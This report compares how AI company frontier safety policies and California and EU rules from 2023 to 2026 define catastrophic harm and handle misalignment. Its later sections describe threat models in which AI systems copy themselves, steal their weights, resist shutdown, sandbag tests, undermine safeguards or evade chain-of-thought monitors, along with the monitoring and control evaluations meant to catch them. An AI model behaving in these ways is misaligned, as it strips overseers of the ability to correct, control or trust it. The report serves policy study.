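# From Existential Risk to Frontier Safety: Which Commitments Survived in Company and Government Policy

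## The warnings of 2023 and the policies that followed

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will decide whether its most capable models are too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by March 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies give these documents different titles, but this report calls them all frontier safety policies.

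These policies grew out of a public warning in the spring of 2023, when AI researchers and the heads of several companies that later wrote such policies declared that advanced AI posed an existential risk, meaning that humanity could go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. How much the policies still reflect that concern depends on what happened to each specific promise.

### The original claim

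On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

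Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that an AI system that can plan and act on its own may pursue aims its developers did not intend, a problem called misalignment. This can happen because the reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what the developers want, and the training data leaves out many situations the system will meet later. If such a system is also good at hacking, persuasion and strategy, it could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers, and people would then find it very hard to intervene. Bengio and colleagues add that people could lose control even if no AI system plots against them, since companies and armies may hand over decisions because human checking is expensive and their rivals have cut back on it.

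Either route leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This may be irreversible and could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

Bengio and colleagues expect unintended aims unless there are research breakthroughs, and irreversible loss of control unless there is sufficient caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the usual loss-of-control scenarios require AI systems to have abilities that could undermine human control and to actually use them. The report adds that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Bengio and colleagues also describe a separate danger, which is that people use capable AI for crime or terrorism. This requires no misalignment, so a policy can be strict about misuse but contain little about loss of control.

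Eight days before the extinction statement, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which three of its leaders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote about future systems far more capable than people in most fields and about "the possibility of existential risk". They suggested an agreement to limit how fast capability at the frontier could grow each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, which could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. As a first step, companies could voluntarily start on elements of what the agency might one day require.

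The three did not want a halt. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail. They also did not want these rules applied to the systems of 2023, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies, because doing so would "water down" the focus. In their later policies, companies adopted the idea of a capability level that triggers a response. The proposed international authority was not created, and each company judged its own models.

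### From a warning to a rule

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described the risks in more regulatory language. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could pose "severe risks to public safety". Its four examples of dangerous abilities were helping with biological or chemical weapons, mass disinformation, cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore still a concern, but as one of four risks to public safety, a 
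category that regulators of aircraft or medicines would recognise.

Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed reporting duties, enforcement powers and licences. One of the standards they proposed was a protocol under which the results of a risk assessment determine whether and how a company deploys a model.

In September ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and was later renamed METR, proposed a type of safety policy that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those measures improve. It says a good policy needs limits, protections, evaluations, a planned response and some form of accountability.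 Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals in the announcement with originating the wider framework.

In this proposal, ARC Evals still considered the possibility of an AI that could cause human extinction, or one that could hasten the arrival of such an AI by automating AI research. Adequate protection might then require major advances in basic science, and a company might commit to an "indefinite pause" until those advances came.

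The same page contains an early competitor clause, a provision that lets a company adjust its safeguards, or judge its own risk, in light of what rivals do. A developer could continue scaling if it believed the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The idea therefore predates the later policies that include such clauses, and it matters whether those policies kept these conditions.

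Critics attacked the proposal at once. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, objected that companies decide for themselves which risks are worth running, that nobody enforces their promises, and that worry about competitors is enough to excuse breaking them. ARC Evals then qualified its support. In September it had called these policies "one of the most promising paths forward", wording preserved in a forum copy titled *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. In a revision of 26 October 2023, it wrote instead that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Bengio and colleagues similarly argued, in the version of their paper that *Science* published in 2024, that companies should promptly lay out "if-then" commitments to bridge the time until regulation was complete.

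Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gave the fullest account of this form of commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay deployment or development where necessary. Karnofsky's worked example, on chemical and biological weapons, has five parts.

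- Capability: the model can guide a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pictures somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
- Test: the ideal experiment would hand the model to such people and see whether they succeed, which is plainly out of the question. Evaluators use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, more often, sets of questions. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the danger. Doing well proves much less.
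- Threshold: the level at which the company must respond, for instance a better than 10 percent chance that the person succeeds. Because tests are imprecise, a company can leave a buffer and act when a model comes near.
- Safeguards: the company releases the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. It also stores the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.
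- Consequence: without those safeguards the company does not deploy the model or even store it, and it probably has to pause further development once it sees warning signs.

The last part is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. In ARC Evals' version, the developer's response depended on which safeguard was missing. Without protection against misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. Without adequate security, it would guard the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such capabilities. A company can loosen a policy like this by changing any one of its five parts and leaving the wording of the other four unchanged.

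In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky supported if-then commitments but warned that voluntary promises should not be expected, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also allowed for "escape clauses" in early versions. Karnofsky has a stake in such commitments, having since joined Anthropic to work on the design of its policy, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. If-then commitments have lasted, at least as a form, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a key part of the companies' frameworks.

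Zhu (2026) dated the public versions of these policies up to July 2026 in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise them. The dates given below for company policies come from that study.

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI, *Governance of superintelligence* |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, statement on extinction risk |
| 6 July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation* |
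| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 1.0 |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.0 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* 1.1 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 2.0 |
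| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, *Risk Management Framework* |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 |
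| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 |

### Where the three names came from

The phrase "responsible scaling" comes from ARC Evals, which uses "scaling" to mean raising AI capabilities beyond anything seen before, whether through bigger models or better tools and training methods. The phrase emphasizes continued development but attaches conditions to it. ARC Evals hoped this would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests showed dangerous abilities.

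In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to track catastrophic risks from persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. *Frontier risk and preparedness* called the document the team was to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but by December it had become the Preparedness Framework. The new title shifted the emphasis from decisions about development to readiness for events. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described the team as a response to severe risks from misuse, "beyond the challenge of aligning superintelligence", which was another team's job. This division of work may help explain why the early Preparedness documents contain little about misalignment, although autonomous replication was on the new team's list.

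CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* distinguishes between "frontier" meaning the most advanced models at a given moment and "frontier" meaning models that could pose severe risks. Anderljung and colleagues used the risk-based definition. By that definition, a model is still a frontier model after better ones overtake it, which is not how most people use the word.

The term "frontier" became popular partly because it was tactful. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum guide for people concerned with extreme risks, noted that "frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, reminded people of discovery in a pleasant way and was already the industry's choice, while "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction to many people. This is decent evidence that some of the people most worried about catastrophe chose milder words for their audience without becoming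 less worried. However, it is one writer's advice and does not explain why any particular company chose the title of its policy.

### How to compare an early commitment with a later one

The names of these policies varied so much that they are a poor guide to the contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists seven titles for the same kind of document. METR examined twelve differently titled policies and found that nine had capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a policy requires a response. Eight had conditions for halting deployment, and seven had conditions for halting development.

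A better method is to examine each commitment separately and ask what triggers it, what must then happen, how firmly the company binds itself, and who has to act or decide. Zhu ranks wording by firmness, with "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice at the top, then "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and "recommend" at the bottom. Rewording that keeps the same level of firmness does not count as a change.

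This report sorts commitments into four outcomes: kept, softened, dropped and moved. Suppose a company wrote that it would not deploy a model with a weapons capability until outside experts had tried and failed to extract dangerous advice from it. The company has kept the commitment if the next version of its policy imposes the same duty, even if the terminology and section number have changed. It has softened the commitment if the policy now says it "may delay deployment" or lets the company's own staff do the checking. It has dropped the commitment if no counterpart remains anywhere, and moved it if the commitment survives only in another document or in a list of recommendations.

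Moving a commitment to another document can weaken or strengthen it, so each move needs a closer look. A commitment that becomes a recommendation to the whole industry no longer binds anyone, but it may bind more tightly than before if it moves to a compliance document, a separate policy that a company publishes to satisfy a particular law. A commitment can also become stricter in one respect and weaker in another, as when a company lowers the threshold for a response but weakens the response itself. Zhu codes every such case as weakened and flags it. This is consistent but favors the more pessimistic reading, and in a close comparison of two texts it is fairer to report both changes.

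Words still matter to some degree. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* holds that debates over these terms are "not just semantics". A company that stops writing about extinction may well have stopped planning for it, but the missing word does not prove this. A policy addresses the 2023 warning if it sets a strict threshold for models that could escape human control, or puts a number on the deaths or damage it aims to prevent, even if it never mentions "extinction". A company can also open its policy with a paragraph on existential risk and attach no test or consequence to it.

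## How the documents define the harm

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic replaced the figures for deaths and damage in its definition of the harm with the words "existential threats", while OpenAI replaced an explicit mention of existential risk with a figure for deaths. In the same period, California and the European Union wrote their own definitions, with a much lower threshold or none.

Companies set their capability thresholds at the point where a model could cause the harm defined in their policies, so a company that redefines the harm also changes what it has to test for.

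### What the companies wrote

In its first policy, Anthropic defined "catastrophic risks" as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic added in a footnote that some catastrophes "could be significantly worse than even this". In the same footnote, it called harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part important but outside the document's scope. This excludes the gradual handover of decisions to AI, one of the two routes to loss of control that Bengio and colleagues described.

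Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used "catastrophic risk" for anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", without giving a number for "many". A footnote stated that the term "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk", and the rest of the document described some dangers of that kind. At the highest level of model autonomy, OpenAI described a model that would be very difficult to control and might resist being shut down, and it warned of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which an AI system keeps improving itself.

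The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the term to "severe harm". A harm is severe under this definition if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition no longer mentions existential risk, although human extinction would still qualify as severe harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean, broadly, the gravest harm that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The general definition has no figures, but some of the policy's thresholds include benchmarks for severity. The benchmark for novel chemical and biological weapons is an event at least comparable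 to COVID-19. For sabotage by an AI system, it is an irreversible and substantial rise in the odds of a later global catastrophe, even if nobody dies when the odds rise.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the Google DeepMind policy, sets its main thresholds at "severe" harm and a new lower tier at "significant" harm. It gives no death toll or dollar amount for either. The glossary defines the lower tier as "significant but not severe levels of harm", which doesn't help an outsider locate the boundary between the two.

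### What the governments wrote

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on large AI developers, has the most exact definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

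- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, has no such floor. It covers "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The chapter also lists six contributing characteristics. One is that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, which can support a finding of systemic risk but is not required for one. The types of risk include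 threats to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the examples range from major accidents to non-consensual intimate images.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with both the Californian law and the EU Code, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident as "severe harm". OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework uses the same phrase for levels at least 40 times higher in deaths and 200 times higher in damage, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

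| Document | Term | Deaths and injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths (as an example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (as an example) |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
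| European Commission, Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
| State of California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, single incident | More than $1 billion in property, single incident |
| Google, April 2026 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI, compliance document, May 2026 | Severe harm | More than 50 dead, single incident | $1 billion in property, single incident |
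| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No general figure; COVID-19 as the yardstick for novel weapons | No figure |

The documents also need a baseline, since a model that only repeats what is in a library adds no risk. They mostly agree that a company can't discount a harm because a rival's model is equally dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. OpenAI's 2025 baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. SB 53 excludes information that is already public in similar form, unless the public source is itself a foundation model. Where companies do take rivals into account, they do so later, when deciding how much protection is enough.

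### Three events

The definitions concern risks, so they can be compared by asking whether each would cover a foreseeable chance of three hypothetical events. In the first, a small group with little training uses expert-level help from a frontier model to release a chemical agent in a railway station, killing sixty people and causing far less than $1 billion in property damage. In the second, the same kind of attack kills 5,000. In the third, a model copies itself to servers around the world and defeats every attempt to shut it down. People never regain control, but at first nobody dies and no property is damaged.

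| Definition | 60 deaths | 5,000 deaths | Human control ends, no deaths at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | Yes | Only through later harm |
| European Commission | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| State of California | Yes | Yes | Only through later harm |
| Google, 2026 | Perhaps "significant" | Probably "severe" | Unclear |
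| OpenAI, compliance document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Several of these answers are matters of judgment. Anthropic's 2026 definition may not cover the second event, because an attack that kills 5,000 people does not by itself threaten humanity's existence or destabilize global systems. The 2023 definition would clearly have covered that attack. But the 2023 definition required devastation, and the third event causes none at first. If people had lost control gradually, through many separate decisions to rely on AI, the footnote on indirect harm would have excluded that event.

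The EU Code lists weapons capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, but it does not define the harm by a number of deaths. Google's position on loss of human control is hard to classify. It set a threshold for models that might significantly undermine human control, but put it in the lower, "significant" tier and reserved the "severe" tier for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

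Whether California's SB 53 covers an event depends on details that have little to do with how bad the event is. If the model had given bad engineering advice and a building had collapsed on the same 60 people, the law's definition would not cover it, because such advice is not among the kinds of conduct it lists. Sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents would not count either. In the third event the model has evaded control, but SB 53 treats this as a way of causing harm rather than a harm in its own right, so someone would still have to show more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. A model that had taken over enough servers would probably cause losses of that size fairly soon, and the law could then cover the event because of those losses.

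A low threshold has two advantages. It applies earlier, since a model that could help kill 60 people will probably arrive before one that could help kill thousands, and a company using the higher figure could treat the first model as out of scope. It is also easier to enforce, because investigators can count casualties and add up losses, whereas a company and a regulator could argue for years about whether global systems had been fundamentally destabilized. The law sets an even lower threshold for incident reports. A developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code requires a report within ten days if a model led to a death, and within two days if it led to serious, irreversible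 disruption of critical infrastructure.

The exact number is a political choice, though. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. A risk of 75 deaths would be catastrophic under the later threshold but not the earlier one, and nothing about AI models explains the difference.

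A definition with a low minimum for harm does not distinguish a disaster from an outcome from which nobody recovers. SB 53's definition, for example, covers both fifty-one deaths and human extinction. The law lets developers make the distinction by using several tiers of thresholds, but doesn't require them to. The EU Code preserves more of the distinction because it names irreversibility as something to weigh.

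### Turning unlike harms into one measure

The harm definitions reduce very different events to deaths and dollars, then pair a number of deaths with a number of dollars so that either is enough to meet the definition. Both steps are examples of what the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) called "commensuration," or turning unlike things into a common measure. The pairing implies a rough exchange rate. In SB 53, $1 billion for 50 people comes to $20 million per casualty. In the early Anthropic policy, hundreds of billions of dollars for thousands of deaths comes to something like $100 million per death. I doubt anybody meant these as prices, but they show how much the figures depend on round numbers.

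OpenAI's 2023 framework rated cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy on one scale from "low" to "critical". A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest would get the same rating as one that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

The risk scale in OpenAI's 2023 rules arguably turned a warning into something a company could act on. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction, these rules are specific enough for an engineer to apply and for an outsider to complain when the company breaks them.

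The opposite reading is that the documents leave out any harm that can't be measured. A death toll records how many people die, but not whether the survivors can rebuild or still make their own decisions. Relying on measures also leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Both readings can be true of the same document, and the best place to check is OpenAI's written criteria for what to include.

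### OpenAI's five criteria

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI treats a capability as a "Tracked Category" only if the risk meets all five of these criteria. It tests tracked capabilities at each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for them. OpenAI credits Meta's policy as a partial source for the criteria.

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
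3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: the outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

Only the fifth criterion addresses permanence, and its "or" means that a harm need not be permanent to meet it. A sudden disaster from which a country recovers in ten years meets the criterion, as does one from which nobody ever recovers.

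Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", for which it promises further study and better tests. It did so because building a nuclear weapon involves physical barriers and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It moved autonomous replication to the same list because the scenarios were not yet mature enough. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

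Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework now covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. He accepted the nuclear change as reasonable prioritization but thought it hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in advance, especially with systems that act on their own. The 2023 framework had included "unknown unknowns", with a standing process to look for dangers not yet on the list. Unknown dangers can't meet the first criterion, because nobody can trace the causal path of a danger they haven't thought of. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant, so it has weakened the commitment rather than dropped it. But Mowshowitz points out that revising the list once a danger is known is different from preparing for unknown dangers.

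The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for excluding persuasion was the fifth criterion. He conceded that the criterion makes some sense, because a harm that people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation. But a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop the harm, so nobody would want to reverse it even though it would be reversible in theory.

OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need answers from society as a whole. The first argument is a good reason to keep the list short, because a company that tracks too many dangers may track none of them well. The second is reasonable for propaganda and scams, which societies already deal with, but much less so for the "critical" level of persuasion in OpenAI's own 2023 framework.

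The criteria kept some of what was speculative or close to the 2023 warning. OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own, arguing that it could cause a "hard-to-track" acceleration that could be impossible to remedy and could put human control at risk. As a measurable proxy, it defined the critical level as a model that either works as a superhuman research scientist or, for several months, produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024. Commensuration thus brought one of the most extreme scenarios into the policy, but it relied on a rather arbitrary number. Mowshowitz objects that several generations of models could pass before anybody confirmed the speed-up.

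Persuasion later returned in OpenAI's 2026 compliance document as part of "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It gives no levels for the risk, though it does for the other three in the document. Google does set a threshold for harmful manipulation, also exploratory, which applies to models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. Google's threshold is some evidence that OpenAI could have kept the category in 2025 with a provisional measure. But Google also describes the harm as slower than in other areas and social defenses as viable, which partly supports OpenAI's position.

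## Misalignment and loss of control in the company policies

In most of the thresholds described so far, a person uses a model to cause harm. The 2023 warning also covered models that cause harm by pursuing aims of their own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all write more about that danger in 2026 than they did at first, but their promises to act on it have not grown at the same rate. OpenAI weakened its response to models that can copy themselves. Google DeepMind loosened its rules on misalignment in 2025 and tightened them in 2026, and Anthropic now relies mainly on publishing its reasoning about the risk.

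For each text it is worth checking separately whether the company names the danger, sets a threshold for it and attaches a consequence.

### OpenAI

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI presented model autonomy mainly as an aid to misuse, because it would let people run harmful operations that adapt to changes and resist being shut down. OpenAI also said a model would need autonomy to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. A model rated "medium" could string actions together and acquire resources, such as a rented server. One rated "high" could do open-ended machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step toward self-improvement. One rated "critical" could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research entirely by itself.

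The framework's limits on release and development applied to autonomy as they did to the other categories, so the threshold was clear and crossing it had a serious consequence. OpenAI wrote much less about why a model might use such abilities against people's wishes. In a single sentence, it required "dependable evidence" that a model was aligned well enough not to start critical-risk tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. It did not say what would count as such evidence.

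OpenAI gave the job of alignment to Superalignment, a team it announced in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over the same period. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The Preparedness Framework never included the pledge and mentioned Superalignment only as one of several teams that would contribute advice. OpenAI could therefore end the team without changing its policy, and the 2025 framework contains no similar pledge.

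In April 2025 OpenAI split up its model autonomy category, tracking self-improvement but making autonomous replication only a research category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, also became a research category. Two other research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, concern a model that works against its overseers. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards can include planting weaknesses in their code.

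For a research category, OpenAI promises further study, better tests and, where feasible, published summaries of its findings. It reviews each category periodically and gives the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that can recommend changes. OpenAI does not promise to test every new model for these capabilities, as it does for tracked categories, and finding one does not automatically stop a release. It does list "potential" responses:

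- Long-range autonomy: if the model also has a high or critical capability in a tracked category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment.
- Sandbagging: find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.
- Undermining safeguards: if the model also has a high or critical tracked capability, require a case that the safeguards would withstand this behavior.
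- Autonomous replication: convert it to a tracked category.

The response to autonomous replication is the clearest example of softening. The 2023 rules barred further development of a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild, unless safeguards lowered its rating. The 2025 definition describes a worse model, one that also resists shutdown and commits illegal acts that add up to severe harm, yet the listed response is to amend the policy.

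OpenAI's policy on AI self-improvement has weakened less. If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the high level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, but the only safeguard it specifically requires at the high level is better security. Better security makes the model harder to steal but does much less to stop it from sabotaging research it is asked to help with.

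OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment most clearly for cybersecurity. A model with high cyber capability needs them before large-scale use inside the company. If such a model can also act alone for long periods, it might break out of its test environment or disable monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI must address each plausible route to harm with at least one of five claims: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, people and other AI systems would catch it, or its environment prevents the harmful action.

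In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the blog AI Lab Watch called this much better than the single sentence of 2023 but still inadequate. The critic objected that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be, and that good behavior in tests is weak evidence about a scheming model, which could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. The critic also wanted high self-improvement capability to trigger the misalignment safeguards. This last point is hard to rebut, because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it.

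OpenAI's 2026 compliance document made loss of control a named risk category, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category has three tiers. A model in the second tier can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In the third tier, even monitoring the model and its reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and attaches no specific response to any of them. Instead, it has a general rule that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The document mainly covers released models, but it also covers some internal ones where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. When announcing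 the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first policy had a threshold for autonomy but treated the danger as misuse by people. Google DeepMind (2024) set the threshold at a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, and explained that such a model could be dangerous "if misused". If a model came close to the threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development or add further precautions. The main text mentions misaligned AI only among possible future additions, noting that protection against systems "acting adversarially against humans" may need new tests and controls.

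In version 2.0, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) removed the autonomy category and added a section on "deceptive alignment", which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It did not say how likely this was. The section's two thresholds are levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal.

At level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. The company proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. At level 2, the model can do this even while its outputs are monitored, and the company offered no safeguard beyond continued research.

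The policy also explained how a developer should argue that a model is safe. The developer would prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, claiming either that the model is incapable of substantially undermining control or that monitoring would catch any attempt to do so. To support the claim about monitoring, the developer would run a "control evaluation", which tests whether the safeguards hold when an adversarial team tries to defeat them. Once neither claim holds, the model has reached level 2. This reasoning is among the more careful in any of the policies, because it does not require anybody to know the model's goals. But it was written as advice to "AI developers", and the closest thing to a consequence for a level 2 model was a general statement that a response plan "may" involve a hold.

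Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it had expanded the policy to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The text of version 3.0 only partly supports this claim. Google kept the two levels but labeled the section "illustrative only" and said that it had set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. It also changed its description of monitoring at level 1 from "an effective mitigation" in version 2.0 to "one possible mitigation", and removed the explanation of safety cases for deceptive alignment.

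Version 3.0 expanded the rules on machine-learning research. Version 2.0 had put AI research capability under misuse, as something a thief might exploit. The new version gave it a separate section and warned that a model this capable might also be better at undermining human control. Before releasing such a model, or using it internally on a large scale, Google had to approve a safety case that considered both misuse and misalignment. Google strengthened its response to misalignment in models that speed up AI research, but weakened the section on misalignment itself.

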